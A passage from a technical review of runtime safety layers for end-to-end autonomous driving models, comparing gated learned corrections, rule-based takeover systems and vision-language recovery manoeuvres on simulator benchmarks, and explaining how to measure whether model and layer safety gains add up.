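where β is slightly below 1. A state from which the quickest safe return takes n steps ends up with a value of β to the power n, and a state with no way back ends up with 0.

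Suppose a car can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres from the centre of its lane, with a barrier at 4 metres. The model steers the car to the centre from 0 or 1 metre, but lets it drift outwards by a metre per step from 2 or 3 metres. The first pass of F removes the state at 3 metres, because the car hits the barrier on the next step. The second pass removes the state at 2 metres, because the car drifts to 3 metres. This leaves 0 and 1 metre as the feasible set. If a correction can move the car inwards by a metre per step and β is 0.9, G is 0.9 at 2 metres and 0.81 at 3 metres, so both states are recoverable.

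The layer's output is

final plan = model's plan + gate × correction

and the model's weights stay frozen. The gate is 0 in the feasible set, so the plan there is exactly the model's own. It switches to 1 when the car enters the recoverable set and back to 0 when the car returns to the feasible set. Guan and Li trained the correction by reinforcement learning to make that return as fast as possible.

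### Speeding up to avoid a crash

One test scene shows a repair that a braking layer could not have made. The car was slowing for a red light while another vehicle waited to enter from the side. When that vehicle pulled out, the model braked harder but still hit it.

With the layer, the gate opened three times, for a total of about two seconds. The corrections raised the car's speed from 7.3 to 8.2 metres per second and moved its path slightly to the left. The car passed in front of the other vehicle with 53 centimetres to spare. When Guan and Li removed either of the first two corrections, the car crashed. Removing the third only reduced the gap to 45 centimetres.

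The repair is less reassuring than it looks. The other vehicle repeated its recorded movements, so the test can't show how a real driver would have reacted to a car that sped up. The training also counted only collisions and road departures as failures, so nothing discouraged the layer from accelerating towards a red light.

### From 244 unsafe scenes to 140

The main test used 1,708 nuPlan scenarios, many chosen because they were rare or hazardous. The model alone had a collision or left the drivable area in 244 of them. For comparison, Guan and Li also retrained all of the model's weights by reinforcement learning.

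| System | Unsafe scenes repaired | Safe scenes kept safe | Unsafe scenes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 1,464 of 1,464 | 244 |
| Frozen model with gated correction | 117 of 244 (48.0%) | 1,451 of 1,464 (99.1%) | 140 |
| Model retrained by reinforcement learning | 111 of 244 (45.5%) | 871 of 1,464 (59.5%) | 726 |

Guan and Li report a 48 per cent reduction in safety incidents, but that figure omits the 13 scenes that the layer made unsafe. With those included, the number of unsafe scenes fell by 43 per cent, from 244 to 140. By the same condition as before, the layer would bring a net benefit if more than about one scene in 55 were unsafe without it. That is a much better balance than ADReFT's, although the two tests used different scenes and driving systems.

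Retraining repaired nearly as many unsafe scenes but broke 593 safe ones, which tripled the total number of unsafe scenes. It is a weak baseline because the model was retrained only on scenes it had failed. Safety training that also includes ordinary driving might break far fewer safe scenes. The comparison still shows the value of the gate. The layer trained on the same narrow data, but its mistakes could affect the driving only while the gate was open.

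On the originally safe scenes, the gate was open 1.2 per cent of the time, and the average scores for comfort, progress and traffic rules changed by less than half a point. On the originally unsafe scenes, it was open 39 per cent of the time, so the layer did much of the driving there.

### The theorem and the neural networks

Guan and Li prove that the car stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in the feasible or the recoverable set. Much of this follows from the definitions, since a recoverable state is one from which a safe return exists. The proof assumes that:

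- apart from the disturbances, the next state depends only on the present state and the car's action
- F and G are correct for every state
- the correction always takes the fastest safe way back.

None of this holds exactly in traffic, because real scenes have too many possible states to calculate F and G directly. Neural networks estimate both instead. The network for F learns from simulated drives of limited length, which may end safely just before something would have gone wrong. The network for G learns from attempted recoveries. An attempt counts as successful when the first network classifies the car as back in the feasible set, so errors in the estimate of F can carry over to the estimate of G.

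The gate opens when the estimate of F is below 0.3 and the estimate of G is at least 0.1, and it closes when the estimate of F rises above 0.9. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 stops the layer from switching on and off repeatedly. In the theory, any value of G above zero means a safe return is certain if the car takes the right actions. In practice, an estimate of 0.1 could mean a slow but certain recovery or a quick one that usually fails.

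The test results show how often the estimates were wrong. If a drive stays safe under the model alone, every state along it should be feasible and the gate should never open. It opened in about 85 of the 1,464 such drives (5.8 per cent). Some of these might have ended in a crash if the simulation had run for longer, but the layer made 13 of the 1,464 unsafe, which the theorem rules out when F and G are exact. The gate also never opened in about 42 of the 244 unsafe scenes.

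The design also doesn't cover states that are safe for a skilled driver but offer no way back to the model's feasible set. Guan and Li found examples on a simulated slip road. The gate doesn't open in these states, so the model continues towards a crash that a plain emergency stop might have prevented. A developer could close this gap by adding a braking fallback for states where F and G are both low.

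### Is learning better than a simple script?

A learned layer should outperform simpler alternatives, but there is little evidence that it does. Cheng and colleagues' layer repaired more collisions than either a time-to-collision rule or hard braking in unfamiliar scenes. But a single time-to-collision threshold is a much weaker baseline than the reachable sets or predictive filters that other researchers have built. Guan and Li compared their layer only with the original and retrained models, so their results can't show whether a fixed-rule layer would have done as well.

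The robot-arm study by Sheng and colleagues is a reason to insist on comparing learned correctors with simple scripted ones. They added a small learned corrector to a frozen model and tested it on four tasks. It helped on one, raising the success rate by 13.5 percentage points. They then replaced the corrector with a script that moved the arm back to where it had been 120 steps earlier and let the model try again. The script raised the success rate by 14.9 points, and they detected no difference between the two. The result may not carry over to driving, because a car in traffic can't simply reverse to where it was a few seconds ago, but it shows that a good score for a learned corrector doesn't prove the learning was needed.

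Hand-written logic can also produce large gains in driving. In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a neural network only to locate objects in the camera images, and fixed rules handle everything after that. Argus predicts the movement of the car and other road users over the next three seconds. It takes over when enough of its last few checks forecast a collision or a missed stop signal, or when the car has stalled. A conventional controller then drives around the obstacle or brakes, and the driving model regains control after 20 clear checks in a row.

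On Bench2Drive, Argus raised UniAD's Driving Score from 44.6 to 68.6 and its Success Rate from 14 to 40 per cent. With exact object positions from the simulator, the figures were 75.9 and 52 per cent, so Argus lost a substantial part of the possible gain to imperfect perception. The paper's headline improvement of 150 per cent is less informative because it averages a 54 per cent rise on Bench2Drive with a 247 per cent rise on a set of long routes, where the scores went from below 1 to about 2 out of 100.

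The takeover rule is easy to adjust, but a stricter rule that reduces unnecessary takeovers can also miss more violations. In a ten-route test with UniAD, a version that took over after a single alarm caught every violation, but 70 per cent of its takeovers were unnecessary. A version that waited for about eight alarms in ten checks reduced that share to 40 per cent but missed half of the violations. The chosen setting lies between these two. Across all three models and the full set of routes, it caught 94 per cent of violations, and 36 per cent of its takeovers were unnecessary.

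Argus also has a safety guarantee, which assumes accurate perception. Its assumption about braking is questionable too, because Wang and colleagues set the braking rate in the controller's speed formula to 20 metres per second squared, roughly twice what ordinary tyres can achieve on a dry road.

### What becomes harder to inspect

Using a learned network weakens the original argument for a runtime layer, which depended on the layer being simple enough to check. If Argus brakes unnecessarily, an engineer can find the check that triggered the braking, see which object Argus had misplaced and change the rule. With ADReFT, the engineer can trace the same mistake only to a high danger score from a 17-megabyte network. Retraining the network may fix that mistake but also change how the layer behaves in other situations.

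Learning brings a benefit in return for the loss, because nobody knows how to write rules for every kind of traffic. *EvoEye* (2026) describes a monitor that learns to predict crashes from the internal signals of several driving modules, on the grounds that people struggle to identify by hand which signals matter. Cheng and colleagues' labels were coarse, but in their test the trained monitor flagged 80 per cent of the frames labelled dangerous for Roach, while the time-to-collision rule flagged only 9 per cent.

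Guan and Li's layer is also specific to one model. Its F network takes the model's internal features as input, and the feasible set changes whenever the model does. A developer would have to train and test the layer again after each model update. A layer based on stopping distances doesn't have this problem.

One response is to monitor the learned safety estimate as well. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this for a learned barrier function, and in one of its tests an alarm makes a robot arm stop and lock its joints. According to the paper, false alarms from this extra monitor can disrupt runs that would have gone normally.

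### Learning within fixed limits

Another response is to keep the certified filter and let a network choose only how cautious the filter should be. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) start from a barrier-function filter with an adjustable γ, the largest fraction of the safety margin that can be lost in one step. If the margin is 10 metres, a γ of 0.08 lets it shrink by at most 0.8 metres, and a γ of 0.55 by at most 5.5 metres. Every setting in this range is safe as long as the filter's assumptions hold.

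A second network measures how familiar the sensor readings are, and the filter becomes more cautious as they become less familiar. Borquez and Fisac tested this on simulated small-scale racing cars, with a model that steered from lidar scans. They ran 60 laps with each version, first at the grip the filter assumed and then at much lower grip.

| Filter | Crashes, normal grip | Lap time, normal grip | Crashes, low grip | Lap time, low grip |
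|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Always cautious | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Set by familiarity | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

With normal grip, a mistake by the familiarity network can slow the car but not make it unsafe, because the certificate covers every setting the network can choose. With low grip the certificate no longer applies, and the good result depended partly on the tracks. The network couldn't detect the slippery surface. Its confidence dropped at sharp corners because the training tracks had none, and those corners happened to be where the car needed more grip. On a slippery but familiar bend, its confidence would have been high and the filter would have stayed permissive.

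A language model can also do the learning offline and produce rules that people can read. In *FIXDRIVE*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo the rule that a car had broken and two pictures of the drive, one from the moment of the violation and one from shortly before it. The model returned a short program in a language designed for driving rules. One such program sets the cruising speed to 30 kilometres per hour at a junction when the light is green and an obstacle is within 20 metres. Each attempt took less than 15 minutes and cost about 8 US cents.

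Many of the programs didn't work. The share that fixed the violation ranged from 15 to 100 per cent across eight problem scenes. These failures matter less than they would in a moving car, because a developer can test each program in simulation and discard those that fail. Sun and colleagues then loaded the generated rules into Apollo, a modular driving system, and ran 269 everyday scenarios. Completed journeys rose from 244 to 253, and accidents fell from nine to eight.

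These programs change Apollo's settings, such as its following distance and its stopping distance at red lights. An end-to-end model has no such settings, so a developer would have to put the rules into a separate layer that limits the model's plans.

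## Can the layer get the car moving again after stopping it?

The layer can often get the car moving again if it can propose manoeuvres as well as brake. A layer that only brakes prevents a crash but leaves the model to continue from a position that was rare in its training, such as stopped close behind an obstacle that a competent driver would have steered around. In the most detailed test so far, adding manoeuvres to a braking-only layer raised the Success Rate from 74 to 83 per cent but nearly tripled the number of collisions.

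### Why a stopped car stays stopped

Models trained by imitation often fail to set off again even without a safety layer. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) calls this the "inertia problem". In recordings, a car that is standing still, for example at a red light, is nearly always still standing a moment later. A network can therefore learn to associate low speed with no throttle, when the real cause is the light. It then stops too often and has difficulty restarting.

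A model can stall for reasons other than its speed reading. The model in *TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) did not receive its own speed as an input, yet it got much further along its routes when the controller made the car creep forward, with about the same infraction score. Chitta and colleagues suspect that an imbalance in the training data caused the stalling. Reinforcement learning can produce the same fault. In *CRRL* (2026), a model trained that way spent between 26 and 67 per cent of its time stalled in three CARLA scenarios when it ran without recovery rules.

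Newer planners still stall. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a publicly released planner on 90 four-second events, half of them chosen because the planner had failed on them in an open-loop test. It stalled in 10 per cent of the 90 events. Further imitation training on local driving removed the stalls, but the number of events with at-fault collisions rose from four to seven. The same training on NAVSIM's data reduced both stalls and collisions, so reducing stalls does not necessarily increase collisions.

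Before a safety layer restarts the car, it must determine whether the stop is a mistake. *CoSafe* (2026) counts standing still as a hazard only if it persists without a legitimate cause, as when a car stays put after the light turns green or waits for an obstacle that isn't there. The paper treats a deadlock, in which two cars at a junction each wait for the other, as a separate problem.

### How AutoAgent0 finds a way out

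Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAgent0*, built a layer around frozen driving models that can stop the car and then look for a way forward. Their most detailed tests used SparseDriveV2, an end-to-end model that receives images from six cameras and produces many candidate plans. The layer works as follows:

1. It checks the scene independently. A separate detector uses a camera, lidar and radar to list nearby objects. The layer looks for detections that the lidar doesn't confirm and for solid shapes in the lidar data that no detection explains. It can send a marked camera image of a doubtful object to a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers "keep", "drop" or "uncertain".
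2. A rule-based verifier scores the driving model's plans against this corrected scene. If any plan passes, the car follows the best of them.
3. If none passes, a vision-language model receives front-camera images, the route instruction and the reasons for the rejection. It picks from a library of fifteen manoeuvres, which include waiting, creeping, reversing, changing lanes, passing an obstacle on either side and making a three-point turn.
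4. Ordinary code turns the choice into paths. To pass an obstacle in the next lane, for instance, it tries different sideways distances, lengths and speeds. The verifier scores each path, and the car follows the best one that passes.
5. If every path fails, the vision-language model chooses again with the reasons for the failure in front of it, and the layer excludes the type of manoeuvre that failed. After three unsuccessful calls the car brakes.
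6. When the manoeuvre ends, the verifier looks at the driving model's plans again. The model resumes control if one passes.

The verifier's score is a variant of the PDM score, with lane keeping in place of comfort:

score = NC × DAC × VRU × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × LK) / 12

NC, DAC, TTC and EP again cover collisions, the drivable area, time to collision and progress. VRU is 0 if the car would come too close to hitting a pedestrian, and LK is 0 if the plan ends far from the centre of a lane. A plan passes if it scores at least 0.43. If two of the three terms in the brackets are zero, the score is at most 5/12 (about 0.42), so a plan can pass with at most one of them at zero.

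As in NAVSIM, a plan to stand still can score 7/12 (0.58), which is enough to pass. The score alone therefore can't reveal a stall, and the layer has a separate check for persistent blockages.

In one scene, a vehicle blocked the lane. Claude Opus 5, the vision-language model in the main tests, selected a pass on the right. When the forward and sideways attempts failed, it selected reverse and then the right side again, and the car completed the route without a collision. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, wrongly assessed how the other vehicle was moving and which side had room. It switched from creeping to swerving and back to creeping, and the run ended with a collision and a timeout.

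### What each part contributed

Liu and colleagues added the parts one at a time on Fail2Drive. Until they added the last one, the layer could do nothing but brake when it rejected all of the model's plans.

| System | Success Rate | Driving Score | Collisions per 100 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 66.5 | 44.5 |
| With the verifier | 60.0% | 69.1 | 9.5 |
| With scene checks as well | 74.0% | 76.0 | 5.0 |
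| With recovery as well | 83.4% | 80.0 | 14.5 |

The verifier prevented nearly four-fifths of the collisions, but fewer routes succeeded. Most of the prevented crashes must have turned into stops or other failures, and some routes the model would have completed alone must have failed too.

Better scene information then improved both safety and success. The layer braked for fewer nonexistent objects and missed fewer real ones. Part of this gain may come from two extra detectors, for pedestrians and static obstacles, which the team had trained on annotated sensor data from the same simulator. The tests didn't measure their effect separately. Success rose further when the layer used exact object positions from the simulator.

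Recovery added 9.4 successes and 9.5 collisions per 100 routes, or about one more collision for each additional success, although some routes may have had several collisions. With recovery, the system still had only a third as many collisions as the model alone. But a developer who already has a good braking layer would compare the last two rows, where adding recovery makes the car more useful but less safe.

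Other tests varied how the layer chose its manoeuvre:

| Choice of manoeuvre | Success Rate | Collisions per 100 routes |
|---|---|---|
| Brake only | 74.0% | 5.0 |
| Random | 73.0% | 21.0 |
| Vision-language model | 77.0% | 12.5 |
| The same, with a search over distances and speeds | 77.3% | 20.0 |
| The same, with up to three attempts but no feedback | 77.3% | 12.5 |
| The same, with feedback after each rejection | 83.4% | 14.5 |

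Random manoeuvres quadrupled collisions with no benefit. The largest improvement came from telling the vision-language model why its last choice failed. The same number of attempts without that information added no successes.

The table lacks a version that tries every available manoeuvre and picks the highest-scoring one, with no language model involved. The verifier needs about 80 milliseconds to score a batch of plans, so this search might take less time than one request to the vision-language model. In the robot-arm study by Sheng and colleagues, a simple script matched a learned corrector, which is a reason to test this version.

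*ROSE-Drive* includes a comparison of this kind. Its layer also uses a vision-language model, which picks driving tasks such as merging or passing an obstacle. The comparison covered 62 routes, some chosen because the driving model did badly on them. The driving model alone succeeded on 39 routes and the full system on 60. With small decision trees in place of the vision-language model, the system succeeded on 50, keeping about half of the gain.

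### Other layers on the same routes

Liu and colleagues also compared AutoAgent0 with six other layers around the same frozen model, using 160 Fail2Drive routes and one run per route. Two of the six correct the model's plan with model predictive control (MPC), which optimises the next few seconds of driving, as a predictive safety filter does. The uncertainty monitor slows the car when the model's scores for its candidate plans are close together. AESOP, an earlier method tested in two versions, uses a language model to decide whether to continue or head for a stopping area when a scene looks unusual. It then plans the path with MPC.

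| Layer | Driving Score | Success Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 63.8% |
| RSS distance rule | 69.5 | 55.6% |
| MPC, speed only | 67.7 | 48.8% |
| MPC, speed and steering | 62.7 | 56.3% |
| Uncertainty monitor | 67.6 | 46.3% |
| AESOP, adapted | 51.0 | 48.8% |
| AESOP with AutoAgent0's manoeuvres | 62.6 | 61.3% |
| AutoAgent0 | 80.7 | 83.8% |

All six alternatives lowered the Success Rate compared with the bare model, but three of them raised the Driving Score. This combination occurs when a layer prevents collisions but leaves the car stuck. In one run, the speed-only MPC layer braked for an obstacle and then stalled until time ran out. AutoAgent0 detected the lack of progress and passed the obstacle on the left.

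The MPC layer that could steer completed more routes than the one that couldn't, but its Driving Score was lower. Liu and colleagues think collisions from unsafe sideways moves may explain the lower score. Giving AESOP the library of manoeuvres raised its success by 12.5 percentage points, but it still did slightly worse than using no layer.

The comparison's setup favours AutoAgent0 in some respects. A rival layer's correction took effect only if it passed AutoAgent0's verifier and scored higher than the model's own plan. In one scene, the RSS layer called for braking as crossing animals approached, but the model's plan scored higher, so the car kept going and later braked too late to avoid a collision. The RSS result therefore shows how RSS performs when its corrections can be rejected. An RSS layer that could always override the model might have prevented more crashes and caused more stalls.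 AutoAgent0's pass mark of 0.43 was also the best of six that the team tried on 34 routes from the benchmark, but they report no similar search for the settings of the RSS and MPC layers.

### Why one distance rule helped and another did not

The neuro-symbolic guard, which also uses an RSS-style stopping margin, raised the success rate on Fail2Drive's altered routes by more than 10 percentage points. In the AutoAgent0 comparison, RSS lowered the success rate on such routes from 52.5 to 45 per cent. Several differences could explain the contrast.

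The guard worked with a stronger model, TransFuser v6, which succeeds on 93 per cent of familiar routes by itself, compared with 75 per cent for SparseDriveV2 in this test. Braking turns a crash into a success only if the model can then finish the route, and a weaker model is less likely to do so.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues check only obstacles in a corridor around the model's planned path, whereas the RSS layer checks the car's distance from every road user or obstacle that the separate detector reports. The RSS layer assumes a response time of one second, and that its own car brakes at 4 m/s² and the car in front at 8 m/s². If both cars travel at 10 m/s, the required gap is about 23 metres, or more than two seconds of driving. A model that follows more closely will trigger the brakes repeatedly.

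The guard's fallback mainly limits the pedals. It restricts steering only to keep the car from losing grip in fast turns, so a car that has slowed can still follow the model's path around an obstacle. The RSS layer's fallback replaces the whole plan with braking, and the layer withdraws the braking request only after three safe checks in a row. With these settings, even a stationary car is in violation if it is less than 1.5 metres behind an obstacle.

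Chance may also have contributed. The RSS layer completed 89 of the 160 routes and the bare model 102. If the runs were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 5.5 percentage points, so the 8-point drop could be due to chance. The drops for the speed-only MPC layer and the uncertainty monitor, 15 and 17.5 points, are less likely to be. The guard's result comes from three runs per route, but its baseline comes from a public leaderboard. We therefore can't tell from these two studies whether a distance rule helps on this benchmark. Testing both layers on both models, with the same detector and several runs, could answer that question.

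### When is the model ready to drive again?

A manoeuvre can succeed and still leave the car in a situation that the model handles badly. AutoAgent0 returns control to the model once the manoeuvre has ended and one of the model's plans passes the verifier. Its designers report that 67 per cent of recoveries with a known outcome led to at least five seconds of normal driving by the model. In the others, the car needed help again or failed.

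*ROSE-Drive* checks separately whether a manoeuvre is over and whether the model is ready to drive. After a merge, its layer checks that the car has cleared the conflict and has safe gaps in front and behind. It simulates braking, holding speed and accelerating for two seconds, and confirms that the car is not going faster than the model can handle. The model then drives on trial for up to two seconds, during which the layer can take over again. The trial succeeds if the car moves forward or has a visible reason to wait.

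In one merge, the car had joined traffic at 10.9 metres per second, above the model's configured limit of 9.7, and the model was outputting full braking. Handing control to the model immediately would have made the car brake hard in moving traffic. The layer kept driving for another 0.4 seconds until the checks passed, and the model completed its trial 0.2 seconds later.

On the same 62 routes, removing the checks and the trial cut successes from 60 to 55 and led to four collisions with vehicles, compared with none for the full system. The team ran each version once and had developed the system on this benchmark, so the size of the effect on new roads is uncertain.

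### The simulator waits for the answer

In a separate timing test on 20 saved scenes, AutoAgent0's vision-language model took a median of 4.7 seconds to respond when it was Opus 5, 4.4 seconds when it was GPT-6 Astra and 8.9 seconds when it was Qwen3.5-9B, which ran on a local graphics processor. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 47 metres in Opus 5's median response time.

The driving results don't include this delay, because the simulator paused all traffic during every recovery request. The team timed 12 routes, which contained 60 requests with a median duration of 4.2 seconds. Traffic was therefore frozen for roughly 20 seconds per route, on routes that typically last about 40 seconds in simulated time. The adapted AESOP layer did not have this advantage, because it had to plan for a reasoning delay of up to one simulated second and brake if the answer came later.

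Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their safety gains don't show what would happen during a real delay. They say a real car would need a separate low-level safety control running all the time, and a way to handle answers based on old observations. A five-second delay matters less once the car has stopped, as long as the layer checks the gap again before the car moves off. If the car is still moving when the layer rejects the model's plans, it can't wait that long and needs an immediate fallback such as braking.

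Smaller models can shorten the wait. *ROSE-Drive* uses a two-billion-parameter vision-language model that runs in the background while the layer continues tasks it has already started. With one of its driving models, a complete control step took a median of 107 milliseconds, but a tenth of the steps took 340 milliseconds or more.

### Moving off or waiting

The verifier's pass mark sets the balance between collisions and stalls. Liu and colleagues tried six values on 34 routes, with these results:

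| Pass mark | Successful routes | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 29 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.43 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 28 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 26 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.84 | 22 | 0 | 12 |

The strictest setting eliminated collisions but left the car stuck on more than a third of the routes. The three middle settings are almost the same rule, so the differences between them are probably noise. Timeouts jump at 0.60 because a plan to stand still scores at most 0.58, so even waiting fails the test at that setting.

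Sometimes the car should wait before moving again. On the Fail2Drive route with a picture of a road printed on a wall, AutoAgent0 held the car until the wall had gone and then drove on. It also got the car past a construction site on a route where the model alone stalled less than halfway along. GPT-6 Astra, which had fewer collisions than Opus 5 at the same Success Rate, misjudged a blocking vehicle's motion in one scene but braked and waited. When the vehicle stayed where it was, Astra corrected the error and the car went round. A wrong guess does little harm while the car is stationary and some distance from the hazard.

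Passing an obstacle is riskier because it can take the car into another lane for about six seconds. When the car starts from rest, the verifier's main collision check covers other vehicles for only the first 1.5 seconds. An oncoming car at 15 metres per second travels 22.5 metres in that time and 90 metres in six seconds. A path can therefore pass this check even if an oncoming car will arrive before the manoeuvre ends. The layer keeps checking for hazards during the manoeuvre and can brake, but the car may then be stopped in the other lane.

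Recovery also makes the ride rougher. On NavSafe-∞, a benchmark with photorealistic images, AutoAgent0 raised SparseDriveV2's success from 48.8 to 63.6 per cent, while the share of driving within comfort limits fell from 93 to 76 per cent. Passengers may accept a rougher ride more easily than the additional collisions on Fail2Drive. But the collision count can't show whether the braking layer or the one that moves off again is safer overall, because it counts a bump while creeping the same as a head-on crash during a bypass and leaves out the danger of a car standing in a live lane until time runs out. Comparing the two would require the speed and type of each impact and some measure of the risk to traffic behind a stalled car.

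## How can an experiment tell whether two safety gains add up?

To show whether the gains from a better model and a runtime safety layer add up, an experiment has to test the old model and the better one, each with and without the layer. Most of the studies described so far added a layer to a single model, so their results can't show how much the same layer would help a better one. The experimenter also has to decide what "adding up" means, because the same four crash counts can look like overlapping gains on one scale and independent gains on another.

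### Four conditions

Suppose each version of the car drives the same 1,000 routes and crashes at most once on each. The better model halves the old model's crashes, and the layer prevents 70 per cent of them.

| | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 crashes | 30 crashes |
| Better model | 50 crashes | ? |

If the savings of 50 and 70 crashes simply added up, the last cell would contain −20 crashes. Road engineers meet the same problem when they improve one stretch of road in two ways. Gross and Hamidi (2011), in *Investigation of Existing and Alternative Methods for Combining Multiple CMFs*, call it the "fallacy of additive effects", since no set of measures can prevent more than 100 per cent of crashes. (A CMF, or crash modification factor, is the share of crashes that remains after an improvement.)

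The interaction is the gap between the real fourth number and the one that addition predicts. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, give the formula, which for crashes becomes

interaction = better model with layer − better model alone − old model with layer + old model alone

A result of zero means that the savings add up. A positive result means more crashes than addition predicts, so the two savings overlap.

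### Coverage and the break-even point

A more realistic prediction for the empty cell uses the layer's coverage, which is 70 per cent on the old model:

vehicle's crash rate = model's crash rate × (1 − coverage)

If the original model has 100 crashes without the layer and 30 with it, the layer prevents 70 per cent of crashes. A better model has 50 crashes without the layer. If the layer still prevents 70 per cent of crashes, the better model has 50 × 0.3 = 15 with it, and the interaction is 15 − 50 − 30 + 100 = 35.

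Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, argue that the layer's coverage depends on the model. They therefore call it "illusory" to think a developer can save testing by measuring coverage once, testing each new model alone and multiplying, as the equation suggests. A better model gets into fewer dangerous situations, but the layer may not be able to handle those that remain. Coverage fell in their simulation, and assuming it hadn't would have made the estimated crash rate 39 per cent too low.

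The equation also leaves out crashes that the layer causes. If a layer can do harm, as Guan and Li's did in a few safe scenes, the equation needs a separate term for those crashes.

In the example, the better model with the layer only matches the old model with the layer if 50 × (1 − coverage) = 30, which gives a coverage of 40 per cent. Below that, the upgrade makes the vehicle less safe even though the model has improved. In general,

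break-even coverage = 1 − (1 − coverage on the old model) / r

where r is the better model's crash rate divided by the old model's, both without the layer.

Small model improvements leave little room for coverage to fall. If the new model has 10 per cent fewer crashes, r is 0.9 and the break-even coverage is 67 per cent, so a drop of just over three points from 70 would cancel the gain. A strong layer also leaves less room. If coverage is 90 per cent on the old model and the new model halves crashes, the break-even coverage is 80 per cent.

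### Counts, ratios and odds

Constant coverage produces an interaction of 35 crashes in counts, but none in ratios. The ratio version of the interaction is

(better model with layer × old model alone) / (better model alone × old model with layer)

and a value of 1 means no interaction. It equals the share of crashes that the layer fails to prevent on the better model, divided by the same share on the old model, so it is 1 exactly when coverage stays the same. A third version replaces each crash rate with the odds, the number of routes with a crash divided by the number without one. Here are the three measures for five possible results in the empty cell:

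| Better model with layer | Coverage on better model | Interaction in counts | In ratios | In odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 crashes | 90% | +25 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 15 crashes | 70% | +35 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 25 crashes | 50% | +45 | 1.67 | 1.75 |
| 30 crashes | 40% | +50 | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| 40 crashes | 20% | +60 | 2.67 | 2.84 |

In the first row, the safety gains overlap when measured in crash counts, yet the layer prevents a larger share of the better model's crashes than of the old model's. The additive and multiplicative scales also disagree in some real data. VanderWeele and Knol use an older study in which smoking and asbestos together raised the risk of lung cancer by more than the sum of their separate effects but by less than the product. They also cite a proof that if two factors both have an effect, they must interact on at least one of these two scales. Saying only that the model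 and the layer "interact" therefore gives the reader very little information.

Counts are the right scale for deciding where to spend money. Suppose a company can fit the layer to only half of its cars. With constant coverage, the layer prevents 70 crashes per 1,000 routes in a car with the old model and 35 in a car with the better one, so the older cars should get it first. The ratio scale would show no difference between them. But ratios are better than counts for judging whether the layer has kept its effectiveness. In this example, the interaction in counts would be +20 even if a car with both the layer and the better model never crashed, because the two separate reductions add up to 120 crashes and the old model alone has only 100.

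Using odds gives nearly the same result as using crash rates when crashes are rare, as in the table, but not on difficult benchmarks, where crashes are common. If the crash counts were five times as high, at 500, 250, 150 and 75, coverage would still be constant, but the odds version would be 1.38. Logistic regression, a common method for analysing yes-or-no outcomes, uses odds by default, so someone using it could wrongly conclude that coverage had fallen.

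If the new model has fewer crashes than the old one without the layer but more with it, the models' ranking has reversed, and the reversal holds on every scale. The break-even comparison is therefore the most useful single result for a developer who plans to keep the layer and is deciding whether to install the new model.

### When savings really do add

Reductions in crash counts can add up exactly if the model and the layer prevent different kinds of crash. Suppose 30 of the old model's 100 crashes happen at red lights and the other 70 are collisions with stationary vehicles. The better model prevents only the 30 red-light crashes, and the layer prevents only 50 of the collisions with stationary vehicles. Together they prevent 80 crashes and leave 20. Multiplying the shares of crashes that each leaves on its own, 0.7 and 0.5, would predict 35 remaining crashes.

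Road agencies usually estimate the combined effect of two safety measures by multiplying their crash modification factors. According to the US Federal Highway Administration's briefing *Crash Modification Factors (CMFs)*, this can overestimate the benefit when both measures target the same crashes, such as warning chevrons and wider shoulders on one bend. Gross and Hamidi add that measures may reinforce each other, and they suggest comparing the types of crash each measure targets before combining the factors. When each measure affects only its own type of crash, they apply each factor to that type and add the reductions in crashes.

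An experimenter can make the same comparison with driving models by recording the type of every crash. The types show whether the better model removed the crashes that the layer used to prevent or different ones, which can't be determined from a single total for each condition.

### Ceilings

A layer's measured gain can also shrink because the model already scores near the test's maximum. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues reported a Success Rate of 99 per cent on Bench2Drive for TransFuser v6 without their guard, so no layer could have raised it by more than one point. A model at 60 per cent could gain up to 40 points. If the layer then added 20 points to the weaker model and one to the stronger, the difference might come from the scale's limit rather than a change in the layer's coverage.

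*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, a tutorial on experiments in psychology, warns more generally that an interaction smaller than both of the separate effects may come from a non-linear relationship between the quantity of interest and the measured score. The Driving Score may have this problem because it multiplies route progress by penalties and cannot exceed 100. Counting collisions directly helps, as does using harder routes that a competent driver could still complete.

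### What an ablation leaves out

Researchers often test a system's parts with an ablation, adding them one at a time and measuring the system after each step. This shows whether each part helped when they added it, but not how the parts interact.

The order of the steps also decides how much credit each part gets. In the example with constant coverage, crashes fall from 100 to 15 in either order. A researcher who adds the layer first would credit it with preventing 70 crashes and the better model with preventing 15. One who starts with the better model would credit it with preventing 50 and the layer with preventing 35.

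A detailed recent ablation has this gap. Shu, Hong and Guo (2026), in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*, describe an entry to the AlpaSim competition that combines a frozen camera-only model with two additions. One is a set of basic runtime safeguards, such as stopping behind a vehicle ahead. The other is a second trajectory decoder, the part of the network that produces the path, which they trained to keep the car away from the road edge. They counted the scenes, out of 3,625, in which the car left the road or caused a collision:

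| | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Original decoder | 103 | 90 |
| Original and second decoder | Not tested | 57 |

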